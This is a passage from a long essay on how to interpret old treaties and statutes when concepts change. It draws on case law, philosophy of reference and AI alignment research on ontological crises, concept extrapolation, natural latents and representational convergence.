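Lord Bingham went through this in order. He found that the two kinds of embryo belonged to the same genus because they are very similar organisms. He thought the main difference, that one would grow into a clone, was a reason for more regulation. It was harder to say whether the Act was permissive or restrictive, since it both allowed and limited research, but its evident aim was to regulate activities like this one. He also saw no difference in kind or dimension.

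That left the phrase about fertilisation, which the Lords read as fixing when the Act begins to protect an embryo, not as part of the definition of an embryo. Hansard's report of the Lords debate of 6 March 1990 gives some support for this reading. It records that the Lord Chancellor introduced the phrase after an earlier debate about the period following the mixing of egg and sperm, and added that "embryo" would include an egg still in the process of fertilisation. He was answering a question about when protection starts.

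Two steps are open to doubt. First, Bingham asked whether Parliament could rationally have meant to leave cloned embryos unregulated if it had known of them, and answered no. He distinguished this from the question that Wilberforce had forbidden, because it asks only what Parliament could not have wanted, but the two questions are hard to tell apart. Second, the definition uses the word "embryo" to explain "embryo", so the judges had to rely on an ordinary sense of the term that they never spelled out. That worked because cloned embryos closely resemble familiar ones, but it helps less with later embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells.

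In *News Corp* the Supreme Court applied the same test and reached the opposite result. British law exempted newspapers from value added tax, and the publisher argued that its digital editions between 2010 and 2016 were newspapers. A tribunal had found that their content was the same as, or very similar to, that of the printed papers. The majority held that in 1975, the date that mattered under European law, people would have understood a newspaper to be printed on physical pages and readable without a separate device. It therefore concluded that digital editions differed in kind. European law also required the court to read the exemption strictly, so it is hard to know how the judges would have ruled without that requirement.

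### Which change should the enforcer follow?

Lord Leggatt agreed with the result in *News Corp* but thought that courts were treating several questions as one when they called a statute "always speaking". *Applying Laws Across Time* (2024) likewise finds at least four principles behind that phrase.

Like Solum with "deer", Leggatt would ignore changes in language, so a 1487 statute requiring a jury of "twelve sad men" still means sober ones. He would follow changes in values when a statute uses a word such as "cruel". He would also follow changes in scientific knowledge, as the House of Lords did in 1998 when it held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness. He regarded the newness of a technology as irrelevant, so the judge would ask the usual questions about meaning and purpose.

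Under this scheme, the ICJ was wrong to say that the present meaning of "commerce" governs, even if it was right about the tourists. Leggatt was writing about statutes, and states can agree to let a term's meaning change. But without evidence that they did, his position seems safer for a long agreement, because usage can change by accident, for reasons unrelated to why anyone signed.

### Objections

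An agreement's purposes can conflict. The tax exemption in *News Corp* was meant to promote literacy and informed debate, while the Act around it was meant to raise money. Defenders can reply that the role of a clause often shows which purpose should prevail. Around 1880, British judges held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against driving furiously but not under a law that set road tolls. Lord Halsbury later explained that a law protecting the public should be read broadly and a taxing law should not. But this reply has limits, since the abortion case of 1981 split five judges who were all reading the same Act.

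A purpose can also be stated so broadly that it covers nearly anything. The majority in *News Corp* pointed out that an online rolling news service also informs the public, though nobody calls it a newspaper. They concluded that the social purpose could be used to rule out readings that fail to serve it, but not to choose among the rest. An agreement's wording can help limit broad readings. The ICJ rejected Costa Rica's widest reading of "commerce" because it would have made the signatories' limit pointless.

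The most important objection for very long agreements is that the purpose may depend on the concept that has failed. The two powers promised not to cause suffering, presumably to prevent it, so the purpose doesn't help an enforcer who can't tell whether the strange mind suffers. The enforcer could ask why the signatories cared about suffering, perhaps because it is bad for whoever undergoes it, and then whether these states are bad for the strange mind. That helps only if "bad for" applies more clearly to the strange mind than "suffering" does, which it may not.

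Finally, courts may end up writing law. One critic of *Quintavalle*, in the Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, complained that the ruling "completely bypasses the need for a parliamentary vote". The Law Society of Scotland's *Statutory interpretation* warns that judges may read into statutes and treaties words that are neither there nor implied. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks of the High Court's ruling and extended the tax exemption to digital newspapers in 2020, which weakens the usual reply that legislators can't keep amending every old text. A court can safely read a text narrowly when a working legislature can correct the result. But if an agreement's signatories died centuries ago, its enforcer cannot count on anyone to correct a reading that is too narrow or too wide.

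### The copied woman and the right to leave

Under the ICJ's presumption, "human" takes its present meaning because it is a generic term in an agreement with no end date. The copy's right to leave then depends on whether people call copies human when the case comes up, so the power that owns the computer has a reason to discourage that usage. Leggatt would not decide the case on usage alone.

Wilberforce's test at first supports both readings. As in *Quintavalle*, the new being is much like those the clause already covers, and came about by a process nobody foresaw. But as in *News Corp*, the content is the same and the medium is new, and the judges there treated the medium as a difference in kind. The nature of the clause probably favors covering the new being, because a promise that people may escape their rulers has more in common with the law against furious driving than with a tax exemption.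 The owner also could not rely on Guillaume's rule that courts should read limits on sovereignty narrowly, because the majority in the San Juan case rejected it.

If the two powers made the promise so that neither could hold people against their will, the copy should be allowed to leave. They might instead have had in mind ordinary migration, at a pace the other side could absorb. A hostile power could far exceed that pace by running ten million copies on a computer overnight and sending them all across the border. The first purpose fits the text better, because the right belongs to the person leaving and the clause sets no quota. An enforcer who accepts that purpose would let this copy go, but might later have to invent a limit on mass copying that neither power agreed to.

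## The view that terms refer to whatever science finds they named

In the early 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that, for many words, what speakers have in mind doesn't determine what the word covers. When people named water, they attached the word to the stuff in front of them, and what the word covers depends on what that stuff is, whether or not anybody knows. If they are right, an enforcer who doubts that a term covers a sample should have the sample tested in a laboratory. An enforcer who follows the term's old sense or old purpose would instead have to find out what the signatories had in mind.

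### Water on another planet

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is not H2O but a compound with a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures nobody can tell it from water, and the planet's English-speaking inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about "water" and the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam holds that the first was still talking about H2O and the second about XYZ, just as their descendants were in 1950. If the speaker on Earth had been given a glass of XYZ in 1750 and called it "water", that speaker would therefore have been wrong.

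Someone points to a glass and explains that the liquid in it is called water. From then on, the word applies to anything that is the same liquid as most of what people nearby call water. Whether a sample is the same liquid depends on its important physical properties, which may take any amount of research to discover. The features by which people recognise water help them point it out but do not define it.

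Most speakers are not present when someone first names a thing. Kripke uses the example of a baby to explain how a name reaches them. The parents tell their friends the baby's name, the friends tell others, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain" (quoted in Hacking, 2007, *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*). Philosophers call this the causal theory of reference. Putnam preferred to stress cooperation among speakers. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm" because other people in his community could tell them apart.

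Unlike the other views, this theory would give an enforcer a referent that stays the same while beliefs about it change. Suppose a Greek city had promised a yearly tribute in gold but paid it in another metal, which no one at the time could distinguish from gold but a modern chemist easily can. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, discusses such a metal and holds that the Greek word for gold never applied to it, although Archimedes would have said that it did. Putnam argues that we can say Archimedes was wrong, using the best theory we have. He adds that Archimedes might well have come to agree, since he would have begun to doubt that the metal was gold if it had separated into two when melted or vaporised at an unusual temperature. An enforcer who rejects the tribute is therefore holding the city to a standard that its own experts would probably have accepted.

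The theory also makes agreements less vulnerable to false beliefs. Putnam imagined that cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. The philosopher Jerrold Katz thought that there would then be no cats. Putnam thought people would say, correctly, that cats had turned out to be robots, so a treaty protecting cats would still protect the creatures everyone had been feeding. On his view, nearly all the signatories' mistakes are about the thing they named and not part of the word's sense, so they don't change what the agreement covers.

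### What Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed

Putnam's account assumes that old and new theories describe the same things. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had argued that some successive theories are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Kuhn held that a scientific revolution can change what a word refers to as well as what people believe about it. For example, "planet" applied to the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the reverse in Copernicus's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*). Kuhn made the same claim about "mass", because Newton's mass is conserved while Einstein's can turn into energy. Feyerabend went further and allowed that a new theory may leave every concept of the old one applying to nothing, in which case a treaty limiting the mass of ships would limit nothing.

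Kuhn later narrowed the claim to taxonomies, the systems of kinds that a theory uses to sort the world. He proposed that two kinds in the same taxonomy can't share members unless one contains the other, so a dog can be an animal but can't also be a cat. A revolution produces a taxonomy that cuts across the old one, so nobody can just add Copernicus's "planet" to Ptolemy's list of kinds. In Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing*, incommensurability means that full translation is impossible, and it affects only some clusters of connected terms. A historian can still learn the old vocabulary like a foreign language. Kuhn accepted that naming a thing can fix what a word refers to, but only until scientists next rename a whole group of things together.

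The later version is much less alarming for an enforcer. Most of an old agreement would carry over, and a patient enforcer could learn how the signatories used the rest. The trouble is that an enforcer who has learned the old vocabulary must still apply it to a world that scientists now describe in the new one. (Researchers on artificial agents have looked for mathematical conditions under which a concept can cross from one model to another.)

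Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, offers a way to judge which words are at risk of changing their referent when theories change. Suppose a bag holds coins of about 5 grams each and its contents weigh 51 grams. The bag must hold ten coins, because no other whole number fits better, even though the measurement is slightly off. In the same way, Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in contradictory ways but all refer to the same city, since no other city nearby fits most of what they believe. When possible referents are what Norton calls sparse, a word can keep its referent despite a good deal of error, but when they are dense, a small change in theory can make the word refer to something similar instead. An enforcer should therefore count the things the old word might have referred to before worrying about a scientific revolution.

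### A ship at six-tenths of the speed of light

For "mass", the answer is at least two. Hartry Field made this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's physics had a single quantity called mass, while relativity has two that share its work. Rest mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass grows with a body's speed relative to whoever is measuring it. If the rest mass is m₀, the speed is v and the speed of light is c, the relativistic mass is

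m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²).

Newton's theory says that a body's momentum equals its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for all observers. In relativity, no single quantity satisfies both principles. Relativistic mass satisfies only the first, and rest mass only the second. Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity Newton referred to, and that his word "mass" partially denoted both. On his account, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one of the less sweeping arguments for indeterminate reference, since Field's claim covers only some terms.

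Suppose two powers agreed in 1800 that no ship with a mass above 1,000 kg may cross their border. Centuries later, a ship with a rest mass of exactly 1,000 kg crosses it at 0.6 of the speed of light. Its relativistic mass, measured from the border, is 1,000/√(1 − 0.36), or 1,250 kg. The ship obeys the limit if "mass" means rest mass, but exceeds it by a quarter if "mass" means relativistic mass.

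More experiments would not settle whether "mass" here means rest mass or relativistic mass, because physicists already know everything relevant about the ship. The old usage does not settle it either, because the two quantities were practically equal at any speed the signatories had dealt with. Even at 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, they would differ by about five milligrams for this ship. Nor can an enforcer settle it by following today's physicists, who generally use "mass" for rest mass, because they chose that usage for their own convenience and did not discover that it was what people meant in 1800.

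Field's account does show which cases the indeterminacy affects. At 0.6 of the speed of light, a ship with a rest mass of 800 kg or less complies on both readings, and one with a rest mass of more than 1,000 kg breaks the limit on both. The enforcer has to choose a reading only for the ships in between. Papineau (1996) similarly concludes that imprecise definitions of scientific terms usually do no harm and need refining only in the special cases where they leave the referent unsettled.

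Philip Kitcher replied in 1978 that Field should have looked at particular uses of the word rather than at the word as a whole. A word has what Kitcher called a reference potential, which is the set of different ways in which speakers' uses of it can refer to something. His best-known example is "dephlogisticated air". The chemist Joseph Priestley believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that air with its phlogiston removed would support burning better. Phlogiston does not exist, so when Priestley used the phrase to mean air without phlogiston, he referred to nothing. But he also used it for the gas he had made by heating a red mercury compound and then breathed. That gas was oxygen, so when he reported how light his chest felt afterwards, he was saying something true about oxygen. Kitcher (1982) presented this approach as a way to explain how "later theories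 refine the concepts of earlier theories" without the more extreme claims about incommensurability.

Kitcher's approach would often help with the ship. If an annex requires inspectors to weigh ships in dock, the limit concerns rest mass. If engineers used the same limit to calculate how much momentum a harbour barrier had to absorb, it concerns relativistic mass. One word could refer to different quantities in two clauses of the same treaty, much as British judges held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under one law and not under another. But if the drafters wrote "mass" with no particular measurement in mind, neither the word nor the occasion determines which quantity it refers to, and Field's conclusion stands for that clause.

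### One sample, many kinds

The causal theory has another difficulty even when scientific theories don't change, because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. The fossil first named *Tyrannosaurus rex* was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, so pointing at it could not by itself have settled which kind the name referred to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the namer has to pick out the sample as a member of one kind rather than another.

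LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, thinks a little description settles which kind a name refers to. When Henry Fairfield Osborn named a dinosaur from a fossil in 1905, he specified that the name was for the species to which the fossil belonged, so it does not refer to dinosaurs as a whole. Biologists still name species this way, and they generally keep the specimen where others can examine it.

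Signatories seldom take such care. Even if the two powers had pointed to each other's delegates as examples of a "human", they would not have said whether they meant the species or the kind of mind. The copied woman's case depends on which they meant, and examining the delegates more closely would not show this.

Putnam had partly foreseen this. He held that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and he wrote that importance "is an interest-relative notion". A liquid's composition is normally what matters, but he allowed that people might call XYZ water if they were using it as water. An enforcer deciding whether a colony on Twin Earth was receiving its promised supply of "water" could reasonably do the same, assuming that people can safely drink XYZ. A chemist can identify the liquid, but whether its composition matters depends on the purpose of the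 clause. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam, having given up the idea that kinds have essences, could no longer support his own verdict about Twin Earth.

Putnam also accepted that the things a word names may share no single hidden structure. Doctors discovered that cases of tuberculosis share a cause, but some other diseases turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. For those, he thought, what the word covers depends on surface features. We don't know whether "suffering" is more like tuberculosis or more like one of the clusters.

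### Who decided about jade?

LaPorte accepts the causal theory but denies that it keeps reference stable. On this account, scientists who investigate the samples often find several kinds that fit the old word about equally well. When they choose one, they change the word's meaning. They discover that the old word was vague in a way nobody had noticed, and what they then announce as the nature of the thing is partly their own decision.

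Jade is his most striking example. The word covers two minerals, nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium. Putnam thought the Chinese had never distinguished them, so their word had applied to both. Levy (2004), reviewing LaPorte's book, relates LaPorte's different history. Chinese carvers worked only with nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite reached them, they saw at once that it was another mineral. They were in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth, and by Putnam's reasoning they should have refused to call the new stone jade. After some debate, they decided to call it jade anyway.

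Gem names show that people sometimes extend a term to things with the same structure, but not always. "Topaz" once applied only to yellow stones, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, though stones of other colours share that structure.

Levy isn't fully convinced by the jade example, because if the Chinese kept distinguishing the two minerals, calling them both jade may mean as little as calling a koala a bear. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't help the enforcer much, who would still have to work out whether a promise to deliver jade used the word loosely or strictly. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that experts have been inconsistent, since they persuaded the public that whales are not fish but left people free to keep calling both minerals jade.

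The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* traces the English word to a stone that Mesoamericans wore against colic. Spanish conquistadors encountered it in the sixteenth century and called it the "stone of the loin", and a misprint in a French translation produced "jade". By the middle of the next century, the American supply had ended, and Europeans had forgotten the stone but remembered its name, which they gave to carvings arriving from China. An enforcer who traced the word back through earlier speakers to its first use would therefore find the wrong stone. The samples that matter for an agreement are the ones the parties were dealing with when they signed.

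Classification is still not arbitrary. On LaPorte's account, as Levy explains it, people could have decided that whales were fish, or that they were not, but could not rightly have decided that whales were rodents. Science narrows the enforcer's options, sometimes to one. The Greek tribute leaves only one option because the city's gold had a single structure, the recipients cared about getting real gold, and no other metal fit the name equally well. Where the parties cared about something other than structure, or where two candidates fit and give different results, the enforcer needs something besides science to decide.

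### Whale oil in New York

A jury faced this problem at the end of 1818. To protect buyers from contaminated oil, New York State required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all "fish oil" sold there, and set a $25 penalty for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty, and Judd answered that whale oil is not fish oil. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* summarises what followed.

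Judd's main witness was Samuel Mitchill, a former senator and a professor of natural history, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include oil from whales, and quoted scripture in support. After a two-day trial, the jury deliberated for fifteen minutes and found for Maurice.

If "fish" had always referred to whatever kind naturalists would find most fish to be, the jury was wrong. LaPorte's view is instead that the sentence "whales are mammals, not fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, and that scientists made it true by refining the words. On this account, Mitchill was reporting a decision by naturalists, which New York's legislators need not have adopted. This seems the better account, since dissecting another whale would not have helped the jury. Putnam's remark about interests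 also supports it, because the law was about bad oil, and it is hard to see why a whale's lungs or warm blood should matter to someone buying a barrel of oil.

Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, who had presided, waited for a new bill that the legislature was considering. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers, and Riker took this as a sign that the old law had covered whales. The inference was weak, because legislators might equally have wanted to correct the jury or just to end the argument. Riker refused the new trial. Maurice then resigned as inspector, because the new law left so little to inspect that the post was not worth keeping.

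## The view that goals can be translated between models of the world

The whale oil jury had to decide what a word covered, but designers give some artificial agents a goal as a utility function instead of in words. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world the agent can represent, with higher numbers for better states. In an ontological crisis, the agent's model of the world changes and the rule has no states left to score. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces this with a model based on particle physics, which contains no such objects, and the robot's program crashes.

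An old treaty ranks states of the world as its signatories described them. If science has changed since then, an enforcer has to rank states under a different description. Some researchers on artificial agents have looked for a general procedure for translating rankings from one description to another. With such a procedure, the enforcer would need to know only how the signatories' model of the world relates to the current one, and would not have to ask what they thought about each new thing.

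### De Blanc's map

De Blanc proposed a procedure for translating an agent's goals from an old model of the world to a new one. Let O₀ be the old model's set of states and O₁ the new model's. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each state in O₀. De Blanc keeps U unchanged and looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent then scores a new state by translating it into the old model and applying U, so its new utility function is U∘φ. Because a new state may not match any single old state, φ assigns it probabilities over old states, and its utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

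The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact. De Blanc therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The best pair of maps lets each model simulate the other most accurately.

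In these models, the agent takes an action, the world moves to another hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. To simulate the new model with the old one, the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one with φ, applies the old model's T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model's T₁ˣ predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar readings.

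De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as Q becomes a worse substitute for P. The maps should minimise the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where each D adds up the divergences of the matrices' columns. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. The printed formula has an extra map in each, and the matrices' dimensions then don't fit.)

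### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting points, and the best run produced this φ:

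| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave a utility of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others. After translation, new cell 5 gets 1 and the others get 0, so the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc considers it barely plausible that the agent should instead stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be the better answer if, say, the designers had wanted the agent three steps from the left wall. The procedure can't account for the designers' reasons because it uses only the structure of the models.

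If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, a case de Blanc does not discuss, the translated utilities would be 1 for new cell 2, 0.503 for the middle cell and 0 for the rest (second row of the table). The agent would still go to the second cell if it could, but if something blocked the way, it would count the middle cell as about half a success. This is because the middle cell resembles old cells 2 and 3 equally well, so the procedure roughly averages their utilities. More research could not change that number, since the agent already knows everything about the corridor.

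The ends translate cleanly because the agent's sensors distinguish them in both models, whereas all the inner cells look alike. De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor translates back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to become either neighbour.

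A map like this might assign the copied woman half to the old category of humans and half to that of machines. That would work in a clause that paid a power for each resident, but not in one that granted a right to leave, because that right can't be exercised by halves. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors never change, whereas over centuries instruments change as much as theories do.

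### Edge cases and values

Dai thinks that people are in much the same position as the robot. In everyday life we treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and treat pain as something like a tag attached to a person, but physics has no such tags. People cope by keeping the old model and consulting physics only when they need to. Dai doubts that this will work in a future with huge numbers of copied people, or with group minds without clear boundaries between individuals. Dai also thinks there may be no principled translation, since evolution put our models of the world together haphazardly.

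In *Ontology Identification*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which looks much easier to translate. A programmer who knew about atoms but not nuclei could tell an agent to count the carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms, as they are in diamond. If that agent could only consider worlds built from indivisible atoms, it would explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that it lived in a simulation run on a giant computer made of atoms. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer.

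The sensible response would be to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and count those instead. But an agent that knows about nuclei also knows about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. Neither physics nor the old goal settles whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide how much frontal cortex is enough, and that decides how much chimpanzees matter. The agent could ask its programmers, much as an enforcer might consult stored copies of the signatories' minds, but it may no longer know how to find "programmers" in its new model of physics.

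Yudkowsky suggests separating such edge cases from the simpler task of restating a goal when every old case has an obvious counterpart. Another of his articles, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, addresses the simpler task. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that heat was never real and stop caring about it, or keep valuing it under its new description. Both responses are consistent, but the article recommends the second as a default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, people feel about Y as they felt about X.

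Under this default, a power could not refuse to let people leave on the ground that physics has found only particles and no people. An enforcer also has a reason to adopt the default that an agent on its own lacks, because parties who write a clause want it to have an effect, as the judges assumed in the San Juan case. The default helps less when X turns out to be two things. According to Arbital's article, people who had valued the "heat" of fireplaces and of chili peppers as one thing would need a more complicated rescue, but the article does not explain how it would work.

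Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, and several colleagues call the general skill concept extrapolation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define it as extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They hold that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, which may not always occur together. For example, a police AI that learned to define death as the heart stopping would arrest heart transplant surgeons. In another of their examples, a program trained to tell wolves from foxes using only pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may instead learn to tell white from green. An enforcer trying to learn "human" from the signatories' examples would have the same problem, because body and mind occurred together in all of them.

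In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places these problems on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car, to changes of ontology in which "it's really not clear what to do". Concept extrapolation describes the enforcer's task well, but it isn't yet a method, because preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible requires knowing which features matter most to that meaning.

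Lang and Forré (2025) make a more exact proposal in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a person judges a course of events by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. They prove that an AI system can represent the person's values without using the same features, as long as a linear map takes its features to the person's and fits what the person believes about the events they observe. This would help if an enforcer's concepts were merely finer than the signatories'. But the framework gives each feature a definite strength in every possible course of events, including those the person can't assess. Applying it to the treaty would presuppose a fact about how human the copy is, which is what the two powers dispute.

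### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist, however strange the other model is. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same world using latent variables, which are quantities that explain the agents' observations but are not directly observed themselves. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both agents observe, such as two parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions.

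Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, someone who knows the bias of a die learns nothing more about one set of rolls by seeing another.

Λ satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows it.

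A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Anyone who measures the temperature of one small chunk of the gas knows the temperature of every other chunk. And once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the particles in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob's model contains a mediating variable M, and Alice's contains a redundant variable R. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But Alice can calculate R from either one alone and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities that always match cannot vary, so R has only one possible value for each value of M.

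Bob might describe the gas entirely in terms of quantum fields and have no concept of temperature. If his variables explain everything that distant chunks of the gas have in common, he can still calculate the temperature from those variables. If the designers of de Blanc's agent had defined temperature as the quantity that can be learned about the rest of the gas from any chunk of it, the agent's goal could still have made sense after its model of the world no longer included atoms.

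Conversely, only natural latents guarantee a translation. Suppose Alice wants her variable to be translatable into Bob's terms whatever variable he uses, as long as it mediates. Bob could use X₁ itself, because anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₁ from X₂. Alice's variable must then be calculable from X₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

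The theorem allows for some error in both conditions. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always match. The theorem implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with one full bit for a fair coin toss.

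### When the new theory predicts something different

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Scientists often replace a theory because it made a wrong prediction, so the old and new theories' predictions can't all match. They can match where the old theory was right, and Wentworth and Lorell claim no more than that. Their example is general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity under the appropriate conditions.

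This guarantee leaves out the cases that matter most to an enforcer. At ordinary speeds, Newton's predictions are almost the same as Einstein's, so the theorem implies, correctly, that relativity contains enough information to recover Newton's mass for slow bodies. But either of the two quantities that Field found in Newton's word "mass" fits at those speeds. At high speeds, where the two quantities differ, the theories make different predictions and the guarantee no longer holds. It therefore covers slow ships, which nobody was in doubt about, but not the ship crossing the border at six-tenths of the speed of light.

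Predictions that nearly match may not be enough either. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a large family of neural networks that includes language models. If two such networks make exactly the same predictions, then under a mild condition their internal representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. If the predictions are only very close, the representations can be far from any linear match. The proof builds a second network by shuffling which internal cluster goes with which answer. As both networks become more confident, their predictions become arbitrarily close, but the mismatch between their representations stays the same. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found some that performed similarly well but had quite different representations.

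Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, and models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) continues the search for such distances. The results do not refute Wentworth and Lorell, who ask only that one variable be some function of the other, however complicated. The shuffled network still has a non-linear relation to the original. But an enforcer needs a translation that the parties can find and check, and a function that can be arbitrarily complicated might be no use to them.

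Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob divide up what they observe in the same way. They point out that some systems have no natural latent, and that even when one exists, the agents still have to work out which word refers to it.

### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The theorem would matter less if minds that learn about the same world tend to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which requires them to already have a good idea of what people are likely to be naming. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the relations among concepts inside language models converge towards a shared structure, and that this structure predicts how well the models perform. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations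 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists natural latents among the arguments for universal concepts, but also cites evidence that humans and machines do not necessarily share them.

Most of the recent argument concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. Researchers test this by giving two networks matching items, such as pictures for one and their captions for the other, and comparing how the networks arrange the items internally. For example, they count how many of an item's nearest neighbours in one network are also its nearest neighbours in the other.

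Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Some similarity scores rise with the width of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance. They corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption, recalculating the scores, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the convergence that earlier studies had found in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The items that were close neighbours in one network still tended to be close neighbours in the other to a significant extent, but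 the distances between them did not match.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in September, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once. The measures of close neighbours recorded only which items were related, while the measures of overall arrangement also depended on amounts, such as distances. To compare like with like, they joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that appeared in both trees. On this measure, more capable networks did agree more about the overall arrangement. When they also required link lengths to match, agreement weakened, and the advantage of more capable networks gradually flattened out.

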